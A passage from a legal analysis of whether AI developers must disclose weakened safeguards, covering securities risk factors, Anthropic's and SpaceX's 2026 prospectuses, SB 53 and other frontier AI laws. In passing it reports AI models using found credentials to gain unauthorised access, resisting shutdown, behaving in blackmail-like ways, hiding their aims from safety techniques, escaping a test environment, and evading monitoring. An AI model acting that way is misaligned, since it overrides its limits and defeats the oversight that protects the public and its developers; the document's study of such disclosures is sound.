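Cruise had not switched off a safeguard, and the Nissan's driver had caused the first collision. Cruise still got into more legal trouble than Uber because it had to file a report, which prosecutors could compare with the video to show what was missing. Uber's choices probably did more to cause a death, but Uber was not required to describe them in any document.

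### Current federal reporting rules

The Standing General Order applies to crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In April 2025, NHTSA amended the order to give companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, including any in which someone dies, goes to hospital for treatment, or is hit while walking or cycling. Companies report the less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly.

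Under this order, Uber would have to report a crash like the one in Tempe within five days. It would not have to tell NHTSA beforehand that it had disabled Volvo's braking, delayed its own system's braking or removed the second operator, because the order applies only after a crash. The order does not include the NTSB's proposal for mandatory safety plans. States can ask for such plans before testing begins, as California and Pennsylvania have done, but a company testing in a state without such a rule may still not have to tell anyone about these changes.

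## Risk factors for investors: from Alphabet and SolarWinds to Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about the material risks of owning them, including risks that have not yet caused harm, even where no safety rule requires a report. Two companies that develop frontier AI took on this duty in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, filed for a stock market listing in the first half of the year, and Anthropic followed in October.

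### What Item 105 requires

A *risk factor* is a statement in a securities filing of something that makes the investment speculative or risky. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for disclosures outside financial statements, requires companies to discuss material risk factors and explain how each affects the company or its shares. Until 2020, it required them to discuss the "most significant" factors. Item 105 leaves the company to judge what is material, unlike EPA's list of emission devices.

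The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, such as a recession or the loss of key staff. A company that lists them anyway must put them at the end of the section under the heading "General Risk Factors". If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must also add a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the filing.

A generic warning is easy for a company to write and may help it in court later, but an investor learns little from it because any AI developer could write that its safeguards may fail. An investor comparing two developers would learn something if one disclosed that it had exempted its contractors from a weapons filter, since that would not be true of every developer.

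### Prospectuses and later statements

The prospectus is the part of the registration statement that investors receive before they buy. Mistakes in it are more dangerous for a company than mistakes in its later reports, because different laws apply:

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which statements does it cover? | The registration statement as it stood when it took effect | Any public statement, including annual and quarterly reports |
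| Is silence about a required fact enough? | Yes, if the fact is material | Only if it makes another statement misleading |
| What state of mind must investors prove? | None for the company, which is liable even for an honest mistake | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
| Who must explain the loss? | The company, if it wants to show that something else caused it | The investor, who must show that the deception caused it |

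Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability under section 11 by showing that they investigated reasonably. The company has no such defence, but only buyers who can trace their shares to that registration statement can sue.

Suppose a developer has switched off a filter for some large customers, creating a material risk to its business. If it omits this fact from its prospectus, investors can sue under section 11. If it omits the same fact from its next annual report, an investor suing under Rule 10b-5 must point to a statement that the omission made misleading, such as a claim that the filter applies to all customers.

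A 1995 law gives companies a *safe harbour* from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as sales forecasts. It protects a forecast if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings. A company selling shares to the public for the first time usually has no history of public reports that investors can use to check its predictions, and it has a strong incentive to sound optimistic.

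Courts can dismiss a claim over a forecast in a prospectus if specific warnings alongside it kept it from misleading investors. This doctrine gives companies a good reason to list many risk factors. But it doesn't cover statements about the past or present, so a warning that something "could" happen may lose its protection if it has already happened.

### Cyber incidents within four business days

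Under a rule that took effect in December 2023, a listed company must file a public report within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material. It must not delay that decision unreasonably. The US Attorney General can allow the company to delay the report if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

This rule would rarely reveal a weakened safeguard, because it covers unauthorised events that endanger the company's own systems or the data in them. A developer that exempts some users from a filter has authorised the change. If its model breaks into another company's computers, the rule probably does not apply to the developer, because the systems at risk are not its own. The victim may have to report the break-in if it is a listed company.

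### Alphabet: a bug that Google had already fixed

Several US courts have treated risk factors as half-truths when a company warns that something could happen without disclosing that it already has. Similarly, someone selling a house might tell the buyer that a burst pipe could flood the cellar, without adding that one did last month. The warning is true, since another pipe could burst, but the buyer will probably assume that the cellar has stayed dry.

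In March 2018 Google discovered a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private profile data to outside app developers for about three years. Facebook was then in the middle of a scandal over user data. According to the investors who later sued, an internal memo warned that disclosing the bug would attract regulators, and senior executives decided to keep quiet.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its annual report that privacy and security failures could damage its reputation and finances. In two quarterly reports after the bug was discovered, the company told investors there had been "no material changes" to its risk factors. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug that October.

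Alphabet argued that it had fixed the bug before filing either report, so there was no longer a risk to disclose. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *In re Alphabet* (2021), reasoning that Google's business depends on users' trust and that news of the bug could still do damage after the fix. The court let the claim over the quarterly reports go ahead but rejected claims over vaguer statements about privacy. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case. Under the court's reasoning, an AI developer that had switched its filter back on could not rely on the repair alone to justify saying nothing.

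The Sixth Circuit had taken the opposite view in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), a case about unsafe chicken at KFC restaurants in China. It thought a reasonable investor would not infer anything about a company's current safety record from a warning about future harm. This view has some force, because investors know that lawyers write risk factors to protect the company. But if investors could learn nothing about the present from risk factors, it would be hard to see why the SEC requires companies to tailor them to their own circumstances.

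### Facebook: misuse that had not yet hurt the business

In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that a failure to prevent improper access to its data "could result in the loss or misuse of such data" and harm its business. It did not mention that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had already obtained data on a huge number of users without their permission. Facebook had known about the misuse since 2015. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the firm had not deleted the data as promised, and Facebook's shares fell almost 18% in a week.

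Facebook argued that its warning was about harm to the business, which had not happened when it filed the report. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one in *In re Facebook* (2023). The majority held that the warning could mislead because it presented improper access itself as hypothetical. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented. He read the warning as Facebook did, and pointed out that the investors had not shown that the company's reputation had already suffered when it issued the warning.

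Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, where the federal government supported the investors. The Court heard the case in November 2024 and dismissed it later that month without deciding the question or explaining why. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands, but courts outside that circuit do not have to follow it.

The dissent's reading would favor AI developers. If a model broke into someone's computer, the developer could keep warning that a break-in "could harm our reputation" until the press reported the incident. The majority's reading has a drawback too, because companies may disclose every past failure, however small, to be safe. Materiality should limit this, but few lawyers would advise leaving out a borderline case when the company is liable even for honest mistakes.

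The SEC had already brought its own case over Facebook's warnings. In 2019 the company paid $100 million to settle it, without admitting or denying the allegations.

### SolarWinds: the limits of the rule

SolarWinds sells software that companies and governments use to manage their computer networks. In its 2018 prospectus and later reports, it warned that cyberattacks on its systems or products could cost it revenue, expose it to liability and damage its reputation. It named hackers backed by foreign governments among the possible attackers. By 2020, hackers linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates that as many as 18,000 customers may have installed.

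The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in 2023. It alleged that the company's risk-factor warning was generic and hid how bad its security was. Brown had written in an internal presentation that the company's critical assets were in "a very vulnerable state". The SEC also argued that SolarWinds should have updated the warning after two customers reported suspicious activity in 2020.

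In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed the claims over the risk factor. He considered the warning grave and specific enough, and thought companies did not have to describe their weaknesses in maximum detail, partly because attackers could use the information. He also thought SolarWinds did not have to change the warning after the two incidents, because it had investigated them without finding their cause.

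He also dismissed a claim closer to the one against Alphabet. When SolarWinds announced the hack in December 2020, it said the flaw "could potentially allow" an attacker to break into customers' servers. According to the SEC, the company already knew that attackers had used the flaw against customers. The judge found that the announcement as a whole conveyed how serious the attack was, especially since the company had written it within days of learning the cause. Wording like "could" can therefore survive a legal challenge if the rest of the disclosure makes clear how bad the situation is.

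The judge did let the SEC pursue fraud claims over a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website. The statement said the company enforced strong passwords and restricted employees' access to its systems, but internal documents described serious failures in both. SolarWinds had written the page mainly for customers, but investors could read it too. An AI developer's closest equivalent is a system card. The ruling suggests that a precise but false description of a safeguard is riskier than a broad warning that safeguards may fail.

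The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025, so those claims were never tested at trial. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

In October 2024 the SEC also settled with four companies over how they described the same hack's effects on them. One of them, the technology company Unisys, paid $4 million after describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. Two of the five SEC commissioners dissented. They accused the agency of judging the companies with hindsight and feared that investors would receive more immaterial detail.

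### What Anthropic reported as past

Anthropic's registration statement, filed publicly on October 26, 2026, includes a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In September, a columnist had wondered in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how lawyers would word a warning that their client might end civilisation.

The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus take up more than 90 pages. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), they come to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. They would take nearly five hours to read at a normal speed. That length raises a concern the Supreme Court expressed in *TSC Industries*, that companies might bury shareholders in trivial information.

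Mills and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted and summarised the main warnings on safeguards, incidents and human oversight. Some describe things that have already happened and others describe possibilities:

| Subject | Reported as past or present | Presented as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Four models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. | Autonomous models could do harm on a large scale with no person involved. |
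| Resistance to control | AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. | AI could try to manipulate people. |
| Safety techniques | Models have become better at getting round some of them, including by hiding their aims. | Anthropic may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended. |
| Human oversight | Models write a growing share of Anthropic's code and do more of its research, including safety research. | Models may do more work than human reviewers can monitor. |
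| Misuse | Attackers have used AI in major cyberattacks. | Misuse in biology could do even greater harm. |

Anthropic largely avoided Alphabet's mistake when disclosing unauthorised access. It reported the incidents as facts, so an investor would not think a break-in was only a possibility. It described one incident in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information.

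Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly Anthropic looked. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company omits how little it did to form that opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. "We found no evidence" could mislead in the same way if, for example, Anthropic had kept only some of the logs. Nothing in the accounts by Mills or Nolan suggests that it had.

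The warning about human reviewers is harder to assess. Anthropic warned only that the volume of work could exceed what these reviewers, who serve as a backstop, can handle, which is accurate if they can still keep up. If Anthropic knew that they had already fallen behind on some important work, the warning would have the same flaw as Facebook's. If Uber had warned investors that its test operators "could" become distracted, that warning would also have been flawed, because Uber had already caught 18 of them using their phones.

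A developer that warned its filters "could" fail to cover some users would be telling a half-truth if it had already switched them off for some people, as Anthropic did for contractors with its biological-weapons filters.

### How the wording changed before the sale

Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so the October filing counts only as a draft under that section. The SEC declared the statement effective on November 18, according to Anthropic (2026), after at least three amendments.

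Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that one change, made on November 2, was a safety warning that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and meeting it would trigger extra precautions. Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models.

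This wording is more useful than "could" alone, because investors learn from it that the company has evidence and that the change may be close. But it can go out of date quickly. If Anthropic had met its definition on November 10 and not updated the sentence, "may imminently" would have been misleading by the time the registration statement took effect.

Anthropic (2026) announced that its offering had closed with the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Suppose the company had left out a material fact and the shares fell to $63 when that fact became public. If all the buyers still held their shares and could trace them to the offering, they could claim up to $20 a share, or about $22.5 billion. If Anthropic proved that a general fall in technology stocks had caused half the loss, the maximum would drop to about $11.3 billion.

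No official had checked the safety claims the way a nuclear regulator checks a plant. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard cover notice that the SEC has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy or adequacy. SEC staff review filings and send comments, but their job is to protect investors, and they have no power to order a developer to fix a safety filter.

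### Candid or evasive?

Mills called the filing unusually candid. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took nearly the opposite view in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and played down the danger "quite a lot".

Few companies have ever warned investors that their industry might end humanity, so the filing is candid by the standards of a prospectus, but it may still be mild compared with what the company's leaders believe. As Nolan noted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who reads only that AI "could pose" such a risk may well assume a much lower probability.

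That probably does not make the warning a half-truth in law. Amodei's estimate is public, so it is part of the total mix of information, and a court would be reluctant to punish a company for omitting an estimate its chief executive gave in interviews. The case would be different if Anthropic had made a much higher internal estimate and kept it secret.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX's prospectus therefore had to cover xAI's chatbot, Grok, as well as rockets and satellites.

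SpaceX told investors about a safeguard that xAI had deliberately weakened. Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes use fewer safety filters and can produce raunchy images or voice responses, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. SpaceX warned that these features could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation.

That "could" would have been misleading on its own, because the scrutiny had already begun. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters in April 2026 that several authorities were investigating xAI over sexually abusive images. But SpaceX also disclosed in its risk factors that agencies around the world were "actively investigating" social media and the use of AI, including the distribution of harmful content, and warned that it might lose access to some markets. It had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because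 of complaints that Grok had created sexualised images.

A reader who puts these passages together will understand that the modes exist, regulators are asking questions and SpaceX expects to pay something. As with the SolarWinds announcement, the surrounding facts keep the hypothetical sentence from being misleading, although the reader has to find them in a very long document.

SpaceX disclosed a product choice that any user could see, while Anthropic disclosed incidents in its own tests and a trend in its models' behaviour, which outsiders would have had much more trouble discovering. Anthropic's disclosures are therefore more useful to a regulator, even though it wrote the filing for investors.

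Neither company had to say how often a filter failed, which users it had exempted or how many outputs people reviewed. Item 105 requires companies to disclose risks to the investment, which they can describe without the technical details that a safety regulator would need.

### Harm to people who own no shares

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticised the company for covering the risks to shareholders at length and those to everyone else hardly at all. He argued that AI needs a second prospectus. This is a little harsh on the filing, because Anthropic did warn about surveillance states, concentrated wealth and power, and catastrophe. But it is a strong criticism of the legal test, which requires a company to mention such harms only as far as they make its shares riskier.

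The usual reply is that a large enough harm to the public also harms the company financially. A company whose product injures people will face lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, so a reasonable investor will want to know about the danger. SpaceX's $530 million reserve and the $2.51 billion Boeing agreed to pay after two crashes support this argument. Anthropic made the same connection when it warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

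Shareholders can lose no more than they paid. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a weakened safeguard with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of harm to the public. Multiplying probability by magnitude, as in *Basic*, puts the expected public harm at $2 billion. Shareholders can lose at most the company's entire value, so their expected loss is at most $100 million, or 0.1% of what they own. An investor could therefore reasonably ignore a risk that a regulator could not.

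A fund that owns shares in most of the economy would also suffer from the wider damage, so it might care more than this calculation suggests. But the materiality test concerns a decision to buy or vote one company's shares.

The reply also depends on someone being able to trace the harm to the company. If a criminal uses a chatbot's advice and never admits it, the developer may pay nothing. Some harms might also benefit shareholders. If AI concentrates wealth in a few companies, as Anthropic warned it might, their owners could make a lot of money.

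Investors' complaints also show how their interests differ from the public's. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter in which SOC Investment Group asked about testing xAI's assets for impairment, an unexpected fall in their recoverable value. The question is sensible for a shareholder, but a regulator could not learn from the answer whether Grok's filters worked.

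Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation narrows the gap slightly. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An investor might argue that a serious threat to outsiders is material because buyers of these shares were promised that balance. No court appears to have accepted this argument in a securities case. Delaware law also lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce the balancing duty, so people who are harmed by a Claude model but own no shares cannot sue to enforce it.

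## Frontier AI laws: California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Securities law protects people who buy shares. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has also required the largest AI developers to publish information about dangers to the public. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union regulates the same companies under its AI Act.

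Under these laws, whether a developer must disclose that it has switched off a safeguard depends on what it has already published, whether it is releasing a new model, and often whether the change is "material".

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that used less computing power would fall outside the definition even if its model were very capable. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition.

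The Act addresses catastrophic risk. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A filter against instructions for biological weapons clearly bears on this risk, but the looser filters on sexual images that SpaceX disclosed to investors probably do not.

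Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the main duties. A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the company's own use of its models. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of them.

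It also forbids any frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about their compliance with their frameworks. Unlike the law in *Thompson*, this ban covers misleading statements, so a half-truth can violate it. The ban is not limited to formal documents, so it could apply to an interview or a blog post.

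A pure omission does not break the ban, and no clause requires a developer to correct a statement that was true when made. If a system card published in January states that a filter covers all users, and the developer exempts some customers in March, the attorney general would have to find a later statement that the exemption made misleading, or argue that the developer repeats the January statement by leaving the card on its website. Boeing's outdated description of MCAS to the FAA raised a similar problem, but Boeing had also repeated that description in later requests.

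A statement does not break the ban if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Someone who wrote a safety report without knowing that an engineer had turned off a monitoring tool would meet the good-faith condition. Whether the statement was reasonable probably depends on how the company checks such claims. In the North Anna case, by contrast, the power company's honest belief was no defence.

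The good-faith exception was a concession to the bill's opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists it among several late changes, with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of independent audits. The exception covers only statements, so a developer that fails to follow its own framework has violated the Act even if it honestly believed it was complying.

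### Reports, changes and penalties

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card.

The developer's own framework explains how it decides when a modification is substantial, and a dispute over a Google model shows why that decision can matter. In February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google said the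 update ran on Gemini 3 Pro and pointed to that model's existing evaluations. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that the update had been running on the new model. Google said it had run additional safety tests before the launch.

Switching off a filter is even less likely to trigger a new report, because the filter is often separate software and the model itself does not change. The definition of "deploy" also excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer that removes safeguards during testing, the subject of California's suit against OpenAI, therefore may not have to issue a transparency report on the test.

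A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would apply if the developer had promised in its framework to use a filter for everyone and then rewrote that promise. If it left the promise in place but exempted some customers, it would be breaking its framework, but the Act would not require it to report the breach.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are confidential. A developer that switched off a monitor on its internal coding agents without assessing the effect would have no assessment of that change to summarise.

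Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer might reasonably redact the names of customers exempt from a weapons filter, since criminals could try to steal their accounts. A marked redaction shows readers that something is missing, so it is less likely to mislead them than a description of the filter that doesn't mention the exemption.

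The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore have to tell the state within 15 days if a model tricks it and disables a monitor, but does not have to if an engineer disables the same monitor.

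The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every 11 minutes. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* limits the penalty to large developers, although the ban on misleading statements covers smaller developers too. The Act does not explain how to count violations, so it is unclear whether the same misleading sentence in three system cards would be one violation or three.

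Violations may also be hard to discover. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report violations, but lawmakers removed contractors from that protection.

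### What "material" means in SB 53

SB 53 applies "material" or "materially" to risks, contributions to harm, changes to a framework and misleading statements, but defines neither word. A court would probably borrow a test from an older area of law.

Under *Kungys*, a fact is material if it has a natural tendency to influence an official decision. That test would be easier for the attorney general to meet than the investor test in *TSC Industries*. The Legislature said it wanted to give the government and the public accurate information, and it told courts to interpret the Act liberally. System cards are also technical documents, so it would make sense to ask what a reasonable, competent regulator with the relevant expertise would want to know.

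But SB 53 gives no official the power to approve or block a model. A developer could argue that its system card is a public statement with no official decision to influence, and that a court should therefore apply the stricter *TSC Industries* test. The attorney general could reply that officials still decide whether to investigate and whether to pass incident reports to other agencies. That reply seems stronger, since a statement could otherwise become less material just because the Legislature gave officials weak powers.

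The choice of test matters most for small changes. Exempting a large group of customers from a biological-weapons filter would probably be material under either test. If the developer made the filter slightly less sensitive, so that it missed 1.2% of dangerous requests instead of 1%, an expert might well want to ask why, but it is less clear that a reasonable reader of the system card would consider the change important.

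A change to a framework could sensibly be treated as a "material modification" if the new wording could alter what the developer does with any model it has or expects to build. A test for misleading statements would not fit, because the change is not a statement that could mislead anyone.

### How New York, Illinois and the European Union compare

The three state laws share most of their text. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest bills that matched existing industry practice became law.

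New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has the same ban on misleading statements and good-faith exception. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The Act also gives a new state office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

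That office could fill the gap in California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that contains "all the information required by the office". The developer must renew the statement when the information it reported changes materially. If the office asked for a list of switched-off safeguards, New York would require itemised disclosure much like the duty to list emission control devices. A developer might object that the Act names only basic details, such as owners, addresses and contacts, and that the office cannot add something so different.

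From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, including whether they have followed their frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, and describe any "material deviations". The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and must send the copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the act the first state law to require such audits.

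An auditor could find an exemption that the developer never disclosed, but perhaps not quickly. If the developer switched off a filter in January and the audit was in December, officials might not hear of it for a year. The auditor would also be comparing the developer's conduct with the developer's own framework. If the developer had promised only "appropriate safeguards" there, the exemption might not be a deviation.

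The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce these risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. A developer that signs the code gives the AI Office a report on each model, including its safety measures and their limitations.

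The code also requires developers to update a model's report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says this duty applies if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the code requires the developer to finish the update before releasing the change.

Suppose a developer judged a model's risk acceptable because its filter stopped 99% of dangerous requests, and then exempted customers who send 5% of all requests. If dangerous requests are spread evenly among customers, the share of them that gets through rises from 1% to almost 6%. That would seriously undermine the original reasoning, even though the filter still covers 95% of requests. If the exempt customers are a few vetted laboratories that never send dangerous requests, the result barely changes, and the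 developer might decide that no update is necessary. The AI Office might then never learn of that decision.

Under its framework, OpenAI also checks every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. Switching off a filter does not change the model's capabilities, so this check could miss the switch-off unless OpenAI had already noticed that it increased the risk.

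| | Must the developer report a safeguard it switched off for some users? | To whom? | When? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Only indirectly, through a report on a new or substantially modified model, a material change to the framework or an internal-use assessment | The public, or the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | At release, within 30 days of changing the framework, or usually every three months for internal use | $1 million per violation |
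| New York | As in California, unless the new office adds it to the disclosure statement | The public, or the new office | As in California, and at any renewal of the disclosure statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois | As in California, and through the audit if it is a material deviation | The public, the emergency management agency and the attorney general | As in California, and within 30 days of each yearly audit report | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
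| European Union | Yes, for developers that follow the code, if the change materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | The AI Office | Before release if it is a deliberate change to the model, otherwise within a reasonable time | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also ask a developer directly for information. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can impose the same maximum fine on a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. For a developer with turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. Because the article covers "incomplete" information, the Commission would not have to show that a missing fact made some other sentence misleading. A separate article sets a lower maximum, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, for misinforming national authorities.

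This is the strongest penalty in any of the four laws, but it depends on how specific the Commission's question is. A developer asked which users are exempt from each filter can be punished for leaving any out. The same omission may be harder to call incomplete if the Commission asked only for a description of the filters.

### The risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to satisfy that law and the EU code. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for each except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

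OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that none of the three system cards mentioned the tiers. The Midas Project objected most strongly to the lack of any assessment of loss of control. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and reached the internet.

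OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the new document as an explanation of how its practices fit the law. OpenAI (2026) had described the two documents similarly when it published the new one. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra did include assessments under the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. According to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

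OpenAI's framework commits it to "publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting", and to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It does not expressly commit OpenAI to publish a tier for each model, and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. OpenAI could fairly argue that it broke no promise, because it promised details and a tier is only one way of presenting them.

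But the framework also states that when OpenAI decides whether to accept the remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". No result of such a review for Astra is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI did one. If it did not, the company failed to follow its framework, which is a violation whatever it published.

SB 53 gives the Midas Project a better argument than the framework does. It requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the results of the catastrophic risk assessments the developer carries out under its framework. If OpenAI assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier, that tier was surely one of the results. OpenAI could answer that a summary need not include every conclusion, and that it covered the subject in other words. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does have a section on alignment, which discusses the limits of OpenAI's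 tests and monitoring, and another on models that reason about how they will be graded.

The argument that the card is a half-truth is weaker. If the card had given tiers for cyber and biological risk but not for loss of control, readers might have assumed there was nothing to report on loss of control, just as a buyer told about two of three planned streets might assume there is no third. The card left out every tier, which is closer to a pure omission. It also discusses alignment, so few readers would conclude that OpenAI had no concerns about it.

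The missing cyber tier probably matters little, because "critical" in the Preparedness Framework describes much the same abilities as Tier 3. The loss-of-control tier would add more to the total mix of information. At Tier 2, a model can reliably evade various detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring cannot reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. An official who learned that OpenAI had placed Astra in Tier 3 would certainly have further questions, so the tier would be material under the *Kungys* test.

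OpenAI's statement that it was confident in its compliance could cause a separate problem, since SB 53 also covers statements about compliance. If OpenAI had skipped the assessment, that statement might be misleading. The company would then have to rely on the good-faith exception, and the attorney general could ask what it had checked before making it.

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cyber risk. The Midas Project read the Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that rating. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and required the extra safeguards only for models that could also operate independently for long periods. It said the model had not demonstrated this ability. Gallagher adds that OpenAI admitted it had no robust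 way to test for it.

In both disputes, OpenAI was interpreting a rule it had written. Its interpretation may have been correct, but a regulator who reads "we follow our framework" needs to know which interpretation the company is using. OpenAI explained its interpretation of the February rule only in the safety report for the affected model.

### Commitments that companies withdraw openly

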